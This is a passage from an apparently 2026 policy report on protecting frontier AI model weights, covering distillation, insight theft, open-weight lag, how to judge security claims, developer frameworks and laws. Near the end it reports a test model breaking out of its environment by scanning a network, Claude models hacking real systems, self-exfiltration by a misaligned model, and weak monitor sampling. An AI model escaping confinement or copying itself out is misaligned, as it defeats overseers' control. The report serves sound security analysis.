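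The ministry is right about the technique, which the American agencies concede is common, but the agencies object to the scale and the evasion. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict training competitors on their models' answers, and a company that followed those terms would have little reason to hide where its requests came from. The accusations have continued. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

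### How much distillation has helped

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also criticize DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million for leaving out the cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek itself said the figure covered only the final training run, and that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

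Epoch AI independently estimated how much distillation would help a company with a tenth of a leading developer's computing power. It guesses, with little confidence, that distillation narrows the gap severalfold without closing it. If that means fourfold, the company would perform as if it had 40% of the leader's computing power. The evidence comes from a few published models, and the size of the gain varied greatly between tests.

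Rivals can collect enough data for distillation to matter. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

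Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory lists Anthropic's Fable 5 among 18 models that Moonshot distilled for Kimi K2 and K3, but Lambert argues that Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3. The advisory and Lambert could both be right, since Moonshot may have collected answers that made little difference to the finished model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers had already objected in July that the Fable 5 claim lacked evidence.

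A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and pointed to engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that losing access to American models would set Chinese labs back only temporarily, and would hurt the independent companies most. On this evidence, distillation helped noticeably, but nobody outside the companies can say how many months it saved.

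At four bytes each, 100 billion tokens come to 400 gigabytes of text, not much less than the size of a trillion-weight model compressed to half a byte per weight. A limit on outgoing data can't stop distillation, because the model's answers are ordinary customer traffic. If developers block distillation, the companies that relied on it will have more reason to steal the weights.

### Knowledge that fits in a conversation

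A rival can also learn the techniques behind a model. RAND's study of these algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A developer that obtained a year's worth of such progress could therefore cut its computing bill by almost two-thirds.

Stolen weights give a rival one model that it can use immediately. A stolen technique is useful only once the rival trains a model with it, but it can then improve every later model too. The study gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had learned this method before it was published could have made each of its own models more useful, provided it had the necessary chips, data and engineers.

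Most of the study's 44 attack vectors carry over from RAND's work on weights, but six are new:

- questioning employees without their noticing
- learning from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- corrupting training data so that a model later gives insights away

None of the first five would be much help to a thief trying to take terabytes of weights. But a two-page description of a new training method takes up only about six kilobytes. A connection that needs 93 days to send a terabyte could send the description in a twentieth of a second. Even at the limit of 400 kilobytes an hour that RAND suggests for researchers, sending it would take less than a minute.

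Some of the most valuable ideas are simple. The experts in the study said that the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Engineers also have to know a technique to apply it, so the company can't limit knowledge of it to 20 people, as it might limit access to weight files. An internal AI programming assistant that can read all the company's code may also reveal one team's secrets to another.

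The study mainly recommends dividing the knowledge into compartments so that few people know all of it. It defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which work like the levels for weights.

| Level | Main additions for protecting insights |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private versions of AI tools for internal tests, and intrusion detection |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
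| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people; no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments, soundproof and shielded rooms, strict travel rules |
| ISL5 | Work only at approved secure sites, no one in two top compartments, on-site living quarters |

These measures are in addition to suitable protection for the weights, partly because the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A company may still choose a lower level for its insights than for its weights, such as ISL2 for the insights and SL4 for the weights. That would often be sensible, since the higher insight levels interfere with researchers' everyday conversations.

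The levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts, who gave yes-or-no ratings that the researchers converted to a five-point scale. Experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofing were worth the money, while most experts from the intelligence community thought them essential for defending against states.

Competitors also work out secrets of this kind over time. Epoch AI notes that several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures, within seven months. Once competitors know that something works, they know where to look. A leading state with its own AI industry can therefore catch up to some extent even if a developer guards its weights well.

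### How far behind open-weight models are

Criminals and small states usually can't train a frontier model from distilled data or stolen ideas, but they can download an open-weight model. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measured this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

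The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability directly. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model it had tested by mid-2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. Most of its 2025 measurements had put the gap at 6 to 10 months.

The lower figure comes from 70 separate exercises, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 in these simulations. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because the simulations included few networks and no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may slightly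 underestimate them.

The lag varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at about seven months on a visual test that uses furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn a four-month lag into one of nearly eight months. But private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly run copy would make the gap look too large.

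All these figures measure how long ago a closed model first did as well as a given open one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time open models still need to reach today's best closed model, which is the gap that matters to a thief. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was then 3.4 months old. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model scored 60, and the 3.4-month figure doesn't show how long open models would take to gain those nine points.

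### Does preventing theft buy only months?

If anyone can download an equally good model four months after the original is released, a rival who steals the original's weights on release day gains four months over one who waits. A theft two months after release gains two months, and a theft after four months gains almost nothing. This is some reason to doubt that guarding the weights is worth years of work and billions of dollars, and it applies most strongly to a single theft of a model already on sale.

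The developer has the weights before it releases the model. If a rival would need four months after release to match the model, and the developer first uses it internally for three months, stealing the weights at the start gains the rival seven months. A thief with lasting access can also copy each new model as it appears and never fall behind. Good security keeps that rival four months behind each release for as long as it holds, and a secure building protects every model the company trains there.

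AISI describes the four-month lag as preparation time for defenders, so the benefit of preventing a theft depends on what they do with that time. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used programs, and defenders with early access to it fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. A thief who takes the model on release day has 1,000 flaws to choose from, while a criminal who waits four months for an open equivalent has 250. If defenders need a year to fix half, the criminal still has about 790, and preventing the theft has achieved much less.

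Keeping a model internal does the most to increase the benefit of securing its weights. Rivals can't query an internal model, so they can't distil it, and they may not know what it can do. The four-month lag describes released models, so it is weak evidence of how soon anyone would match an internal one.

A sudden jump in capability may also lengthen the lead. If open models gain 1.5 points a month on an index, they close an 8-point gap in a little over five months and a 16-point gap in almost 11. AISI warned that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Ruberry reports that by the end of September Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. If Anthropic is right, the lead from that jump lasted less than six months.

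The benefit is least predictable for an actor that can't train its own model, because it depends on what others choose to publish. China's developers will keep improving their models whatever happens to open ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. A gang has no such programme, so its four-month wait would have no definite end if the companies that now publish their best models stopped. Some have already wavered. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba was showing signs of moving towards closed releases.

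The routes suit different adversaries, as the following rough judgements show.

| Adversary | Distillation | Algorithmic insights | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Very useful: its companies can train on the answers | Most useful: it has the chips and engineers to apply them repeatedly | Useful, though its own companies make many of them |
| Lesser states | Useful for narrow skills | Limited by chips and talent, but can be resold | Main route |
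| Criminal groups | Seldom worth the effort | Mostly for sale | Main route |
| Terrorist groups | Little use | Little use | Main route |
| Competitors | Useful, with a risk of bans and lawsuits | Very useful, often through hiring | Useful as a starting point |
| Insiders acting alone | Little use | Easy to carry out in memory and sell | Little use |

The low ratings for insights do not apply to some cheap techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that methods for adjusting a finished model cost little to apply, so a small team could use them to make a downloaded model more dangerous.

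None of this changes the case for protecting weights against the model itself. A misaligned model that copies itself out of the company could pursue its own goals wherever it runs, even if an equally capable model is already on a public website.

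## How to judge whether a company's weights are secure

Most people who have to rely on a developer's security, such as its customers, investors and regulators, never see inside its network. They have the company's own statements, a few outside reports and the occasional disclosed incident. They can still learn a good deal by asking five questions about any claim that a company's weights are secure:

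1. Which adversary does the claim name?
2. Which systems and copies of the weights does it cover?
3. Who tested the defences, and with what access?
4. What did the testers achieve?
5. What has changed since the test?

A claim that model weights are secure is almost impossible to check unless it names an adversary, because nearly any system is secure against some attacker. RAND's security levels are a convenient way to name one, but RAND meant them only as guidelines, and nobody enforces how companies use them. A company that announces it has reached SL3 is reporting its own assessment against RAND's guidelines, unless it says who else checked.

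Which models an assessment covers matters as much as which adversary it considers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, says that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which it offers by invitation. Anthropic intended to use the new model only inside the company, so an assessment limited to models that customers can use would miss the one most worth stealing.

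A company can also truthfully say that it monitors a system while reviewing very little of what happens there. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's summary, reports that Anthropic's automated monitors review all of one kind of internal AI traffic and 0.2% of another. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all happened in the second kind. If the sampling is random, the monitors have about a 2% chance of reviewing at least one request in an attack spread over ten.

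### Why a failed attack is better evidence than a list

Companies usually answer questions about security with a list of controls. Anthropic's August report lists ten for its weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so readers can't tell which controls are limited or how.

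Older lists can raise further questions. In October 2024, Anthropic also planned to set out fake weights as traps and sweep its offices for listening devices (Anthropic, 2026), but neither measure is among the ten. The company may have dropped them or may prefer not to advertise them.

OpenAI's controls are known mostly through the press. Babel's Ukrainian account of a Financial Times story from July 2025 reports that, according to people at the company, OpenAI kept much of its technology on computers disconnected from the internet, required fingerprint scans for some rooms and blocked internet connections unless they were specifically approved. Other people familiar with OpenAI later described much looser access to the details of its projects. Both accounts could be right about different teams or different months, and a list of controls isn't enough to establish how restricted access was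 in practice.

A list of security controls is weak evidence because companies with poor security can produce one too. Suppose half of all developers could stop a criminal syndicate, and that 95% of these strong companies and 70% of the weak ones can show a full list of controls. Seeing a company's list raises the chance that it is strong from 50% to only 58%. If attacks by a well-funded team fail at 90% of the strong companies and 20% of the weak ones, then seeing one fail, without seeing the list, raises that chance from 50% to 82%.

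These invented figures assume capable testers. A team with one week and no employee login will fail at almost any company, so its failure is weak evidence of security. How far the testers got also matters. If they took over an employee's account, reached the weight servers and were stopped only when they tried to copy the files out, the company has one working layer of defence, and a thief with a better idea for that last step would succeed.

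One failed attack isn't enough to estimate the risk reliably. RAND's lowest score means that an attack has up to a 20% chance of success. To be 95% confident that a company was in that range for attacks of a given strength, an assessor would need to see 14 independent attempts fail, since attacks with a 20% chance of success would all fail about 4% of the time (0.8^14). No company is likely to pay for 14 attempts, so the assessor has to rely on the details of one or two.

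If hired testers fail to break in, that is only weak evidence that a company could stop OC5, a top-priority state operation. Ten testers working for three months put in two and a half years of labour. A state operation with 1,000 people working for two years puts in 800 times as much, and it can use zero-days, recruited employees and threats that no commercial tester may lawfully use. Suppose only 5% of developers could stop such an operation, and the testers fail at 95% of those and at 85% of the rest. Their failure then raises the chance that a company can stop OC5 from 5% to less than 6%. A successful break-in is much more informative, because a state can do whatever ten hired testers can.

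The August report contains one good example of how to describe a test, though it concerns the monitoring of AI agents, not the theft of weights. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Outsiders can judge that statement because it gives the tester, the target, the time spent and the outcome, though they would still need to ask which vulnerabilities remain.

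### What Anthropic now promises

An assessor also has to know what a company has promised, and these promises change. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, committed the company to add stricter safeguards, including some against theft of the weights, if a model passed a certain level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company also committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

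Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

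| Capability that triggers the measures | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
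| Automating AI research, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Ambitious research projects on security, and central logs of all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, with controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

In the own-plan column, the company does not promise to reach SL4. For automated research, it promises to complete its security research projects, which it had launched by April 2026, but those projects can finish without producing a working defence.

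The industry column is also less demanding than it looks. For models that automate research, Anthropic wants a strong argument that the models won't make anyone much more likely to cause a catastrophe, including users or thieves backed by "top-tier states". But SL4 isn't meant to stop those states' top-priority operations, and the SL5 Task Force wants SL5 for developers at about the same stage.

Anthropic would also relax the requirement if rivals joined a credible safety regime, since developers in the regime wouldn't have to protect their weights from each other. Relaxing it would save money, but a government could join the regime and keep spying.

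The table leaves out hacking ability because the policy doesn't require stronger weight security for models with this ability, although it makes them attractive to intelligence services. Anthropic can still choose to protect such a model more heavily, and it kept Mythos 5 from general release because of its hacking ability.

Anthropic has narrowed its earlier promise to pause. If it has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

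### The adversaries that ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3. According to ai.rud.is, the August report describes them as aimed at criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days.

In May 2025 Anthropic widened the group of insiders that its ASL-3 security standard excludes. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, and later that month it applied the standard to Claude Opus 4. A company's claim to "meet ASL-3" would therefore have meant different things before and after 14 May.

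In explaining the change, Anthropic focused on the danger that many people would get an unguarded model that could help with weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's refusals than through theft, and it judged that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. This is a reasonable argument about weapons misuse by the public, but it has little bearing on espionage, where a state needs only one employee to steal one copy.

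Outside checks are limited. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, but it must get a full external review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request a review at other times. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and that METR later questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

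Anthropic also commissions a yearly third-party check of whether it followed the policy's procedures. The check doesn't cover how well those procedures work, so a company could pass it with weights that were easy to steal. When a developer says that outsiders have reviewed its security, an assessor should ask whether they only reviewed documents or also tried to break in.

### What the other developers promise

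The other leading developers have also published frameworks. The comparison below uses OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025). Companies replace these documents often, so an assessor should check for a later version before relying on the wording.

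| Developer | Adversary named | What triggers stronger security | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Criminals, political hackers, corporate spies, basic insiders | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated AI research | Leaves out states and sophisticated insiders |
| OpenAI (2025) | None; lists kinds of control | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Sets no RAND level |
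| Google DeepMind (2025) | Those that RAND's levels cover | SL2 for help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for speeding up AI research, SL4 for automating it | Gives the levels as recommendations for the whole field |
| Meta (2025) | None; refers to hacking and exfiltration | "High" or "critical" risk in hacking or in chemical and biological weapons | Limits "critical" protection to what is feasible and commercially practicable |
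| xAI (2025) | A motivated non-state actor | None specific to weight security | Leaves out states |

None of the five companies promises to stop a state's top-priority operation. Google DeepMind's levels are the easiest to check, because they tie each capability to a published benchmark. But SL2 is a low standard for a model that helps with hacking, since it doesn't cover insiders. OpenAI's framework includes hacking among its triggers, which fits the interests of intelligence services better than Anthropic's choice of triggers. But the framework lists kinds of control, and a reader can't tell from that list which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

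### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had been using models without permission. They worked for companies that label data for Anthropic and had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the models included Claude Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

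Nobody took any weights or customer data, or got into Anthropic's core network. The key let the contractors send questions to a model that stayed on Anthropic's machines. Anthropic could end their access by closing the route, and did so on the day it learned of the problem. The "access to Mythos" in headlines was therefore much less serious than theft, though the contractors could have saved the model's answers and used them for distillation.

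The incident is still evidence of weak contractor security and detection. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos Preview had been accessible for about two weeks, and the alert came from outside the company. In two weeks, an intruder could send out 151 gigabytes from a system capped at one megabit per second, enough for a two-terabyte model compressed 14-fold.

The August report describes a second failure involving Anthropic's data contractors. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company ran all of the contractors' traffic without its biological filters. This traffic included 133 million exchanges from roughly 50,000 people. ai.rud.is explains that the setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but anyone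 who checked the log during those months would have seen no alerts and might have concluded that nothing was wrong. When a company says its monitoring has detected no theft, an assessor should ask when someone last tested the monitoring by deliberately triggering an alert.

### The Financial Times report of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. This is the most specific public estimate so far. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment.

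Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, said on the record that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta. UDN reports that Rosen has studied the companies' security practices and now leads research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Anne Neuberger, who wants developers to be required to do more, formerly led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency.

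According to Newsit, Anthropic acknowledged that it needed to invest more against advanced state threats, and said that protecting the strongest models is a national-security matter that requires cooperation with government. OpenAI said that security was a priority and that it used AI in its many layers of protection. In Newsit's account, neither company named an adversary that it can stop.

The Financial Times claim does poorly on the five questions. It uses RAND's scale, so the adversary is clear. But the public accounts don't identify which models or buildings the assessments covered, or describe any attempt to break in. Anthropic has said that the assessments came from RAND, which had no access to its systems. Assessors without access can examine public documents, job advertisements, past incidents and what former employees tell them. They can spot missing controls this way, but could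 easily overlook a good one that the company keeps secret.

"At or just below" also covers a wide range. A company could fall just short of SL3 because its security team is too small or, far more dangerously, because one engineer can still copy the weights alone.

The rating for Anthropic fits the company's own account, since ASL-3 is meant to defend against roughly the attackers RAND puts in OC3. The evidence about OpenAI is thinner because it rests on two unnamed people and Rosen, but the July incident with OpenAI's own agents is consistent with it.

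Earlier estimates agree about states but are vaguer about everyone else:

- In May 2024, RAND found that none of its seven priority measures was in wide use.
- In April 2025, Edouard and Jeremie Harris concluded that no developer could stop a capable state.
- In August 2025, Arnold described America's most advanced AI research as "critically vulnerable to theft and sabotage", in an essay that argued for military-grade protection.

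If the 2024 and 2026 judgements are both right, the two companies have improved, since all but one of those seven measures belong to SL3 or below. But different people made the judgements by different methods, and some of them had read the others' work. The judgements are therefore weaker evidence of a trend than repeated tests by one team would be.

### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

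The August report describes Anthropic as of 15 July 2026, with some later additions, so most of its information was almost five months old when the Financial Times published its story. According to ai.rud.is, the report gives three reasons to expect the problem to get harder. The company keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies. Models improve faster than defences, which helps attackers. And as developers close other ways of extracting a model's abilities, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

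The target can also become more valuable. In the week of the Financial Times report, the National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. A state that learned of this might give a company higher priority and attack it with an OC5 operation. A system built to SL3 would then be further from adequate, even though it had not changed.

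"Security" work announced after an assessment may have nothing to do with the weights. On 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. It followed incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces partly to a misconfigured environment run by another company. Better confinement may also make it harder for a model to copy itself out, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security alongside confinement and code review among the measures for blocking a misaligned model. But confinement wouldn't stop a bribed administrator from stealing the weights.

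### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law on frontier AI, but none of these laws requires developers to reach a particular RAND security level.

| Law | Duty that bears on weights | Who can check or enforce |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and appoint independent experts |
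| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification, by insiders or outsiders | The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish safety protocols, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

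The EU AI Act doesn't define "adequate" security. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 partly fills the gap by requiring developers who sign it to name the attackers they mean to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Signatories also agree to report within five days any serious breach in which someone takes the weights.

California's reporting duty is much narrower. A developer must report the theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. An intelligence service that quietly copies a model and uses it for espionage might cause neither, so the developer might not have to tell the state.

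Publishing a framework gives California some leverage, because the company then has to follow it. But the legally binding document may not be the company's best-known one. Anthropic handles California's requirements in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company whose arguments thezvi sets out, says the compliance framework is weaker than the policy and places no binding limits on models used only inside the company. An assessor who wants to know what a regulator could enforce should start with the compliance framework.

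### A verdict on an invented claim

Suppose a developer called Larkfield announces, "Our frontier weights are protected to SL4. Independent experts attacked our systems for six weeks in March and failed to obtain them." It is now December, and Larkfield has agreed to answer the five questions.

| Question | Larkfield's answer | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | OC4, a standard operation by a leading state | Clear, and a high standard |
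| Scope | The main training site | Leaves out two cloud companies that run the model for customers |
| Testers and access | Eight people from a commercial firm, without employee logins; rules banned bribery and attacks on suppliers | Says nothing about insiders or suppliers |
| Result | They took over two laptops and reached the network around the weights, where a cap on outgoing data stopped them | One layer worked and the earlier ones failed |
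| Changes since | A third cloud company, and a new model that is much better at hacking | The test covered neither |

Eight people working for six weeks put in a little under one person-year of work. An OC4 operation has about 100 people working for a year, so the test used less than 1% of the effort that the claim refers to. It was also smaller than a typical OC3 operation, in which ten people work for several months.

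The test shows only that Larkfield's main training site could probably stop a small team of skilled outsiders in March. It gives no good reason to believe the SL4 claim. Since the testers got past everything except the cap, an assessor should rate the site below SL3 until Larkfield shows that a second layer works by itself. The assessor should not rate the cloud copies. A customer with ordinary commercial data might accept that. A government deciding whether Larkfield may train a model that finds zero-days should not rely on the SL4 claim, and should ask for a new test that covers every copy, gives the testers an employee's login, and lets them attack the suppliers.

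## Presenting the case to national-security audiences

A developer can cap outgoing data on its own, but only government officials can pass a law, grant a security clearance or order a spy agency to test the developer's defences. These officials deal with many threats, and each official will ask what the theft of model weights has to do with their own job. The answer an advocate gives affects which defences the government pays for.

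### Who can decide what

| Audience | What it can decide | A request it can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Which foreign operations to watch, and whom to warn | Tell developers which groups are trying to reach their weights |
| Defence officials | Contract terms, and money for secure sites | Buy only from developers that meet a stated security level |
| Legislators | Budgets, binding rules and public hearings | Pay for tests, or require them by law |
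| White House staff | Which agency leads, and how urgent the work is | Give one office responsibility and a deadline |
| Commerce Department | Export controls, voluntary standards and model tests | Publish a specification for a single control |

Nevo divides the American work among several federal bodies. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate it for two or three years. The Defense or Energy Department would build the secure data centres, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite vulnerable software. CISA would work on staff screening with the agency that handles defence clearances.

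A request also has to reach an office that can carry it out. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a logical choice to develop technical standards. But it had no permanent director in August 2026, according to *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), so a plan that depended on CAISI alone could have stalled.

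Congressional committees approach the subject differently. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the House Judiciary Committee was studying how to stop the theft of AI secrets, including weights, as part of its work on intellectual property. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee heard former officials argue that spy agencies should devote more resources to protecting AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). An advocate might ask the Judiciary Committee for tougher penalties and the Intelligence Committee for counter-intelligence staff.

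### Keeping a lead over China

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gave China's ability to steal American AI as a central reason for better security. He also argued that a comfortable lead would give American developers time to make the technology safe. His argument could therefore persuade people who feared AI itself as well as those who feared China.

The US national security memorandum of October 2024 used similar reasoning. It made foreign operations against American AI companies a top priority for intelligence collection and told agencies to give developers the security information they needed. America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, told agencies to help developers guard against hackers and insiders. It also called for military and intelligence data centres that could resist attacks by the most capable states. Neither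 document required private developers to protect their weights to a particular standard, and Arnold criticised the 2025 plan's light-touch approach to regulation.

By 2026, people in Washington were talking about AI theft that had already happened, but they mostly meant distillation. In April a witness, Mahmood, told the House committee on competition with China that Chinese AI was about seven months behind and described a state-backed campaign "to extract and steal American AI technology". At the same hearing, Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, questioned witnesses about distillation (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*, 2026).

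A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent out a memo on distillation. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* that the administration planned to share information with developers, help them coordinate, draw up best practices and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The security agencies' advisory followed in September, as Townsend reported.

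Other warnings about China concern Chinese models that Americans use. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats cheap, downloadable Chinese systems as a growing danger to US national security. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report comparing them to Huawei equipment, which small American telephone companies kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was affordable and worked. The report's five findings cover the spread of Chinese models, why customers choose them, Chinese government support, security risks and the extraction of capabilities from American models, and none is mainly about stolen weights.

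A legislator could support everything in the April memo and ban Chinese models from government offices without making American weights any more secure. An advocate who says only that "China is stealing our AI" should expect this result, because officials already have a list of measures to address that complaint.

### Denying weapons to terrorists and criminals

RAND hardly mentioned any particular country when it presented its 2024 study of weight security. In the press release, Nevo said it was increasingly important to keep the technology out of "the hands of bad actors that could exploit them". That phrase covers governments, gangs and lone extremists, and it suits officials whose job is to prevent attacks. But readers can't tell from it how strong the defence needs to be.

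Chris Meserole was more specific when he testified to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) named China, Iran, Russia and North Korea as countries linked to AI-assisted hacking, and said that unsophisticated criminals were selling ransomware written by AI. He worried most about poorly defended targets such as water companies and local governments, which skilled attackers might once have ignored.

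Meserole concentrated on distillation and said almost nothing about stolen weights. He said distillation could strengthen foreign rivals and make capable models without safeguards available to everyone. He suggested AI tools for defenders, better tests, and clearer rules on what companies may tell each other and the government, but declined to advocate specific policies. Action against distillation mainly restricts foreign companies, while a law on weight security would restrict the Forum's own members. Legislators should therefore also hear from witnesses whom the developers don't fund.

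### Protecting strategic assets and containing AI

Gladstone AI's 2025 report gave sabotage as much prominence as theft. The report was timely because some people in Washington and Silicon Valley wanted a government project to build superintelligence, and it argued that insecure data centres could doom such a project from the start. TIME called the report hawkish in tone but noted that it took no position on whether the government should start one. Arnold similarly wrote that AI companies should be treated like "strategic national assets".

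Sabotage gives officials a reason to pay for security even when a company won't. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a hidden weakness to use in wartime. The company loses no money in peacetime, so it has little commercial reason to look for the weakness. Defence officials can recognise this problem from other suppliers.

The Harrises also told officials that a model could attack its own developer. They described a test in which an OpenAI model had to retrieve text from a program. A bug kept the program from starting, so the model scanned the network, found a flaw and broke out of its test environment to get the text. They recommended that the leaders responsible for containment have the authority to block the development of more powerful systems.

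This argument became much more common after the incidents of July 2026. On 10 August, a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked the Speaker of the House to hold open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. It cited test models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked other organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology combines both concerns. It wants "strong security and containment" to stop hostile states from taking over increasingly autonomous systems.

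### Khanna's letters

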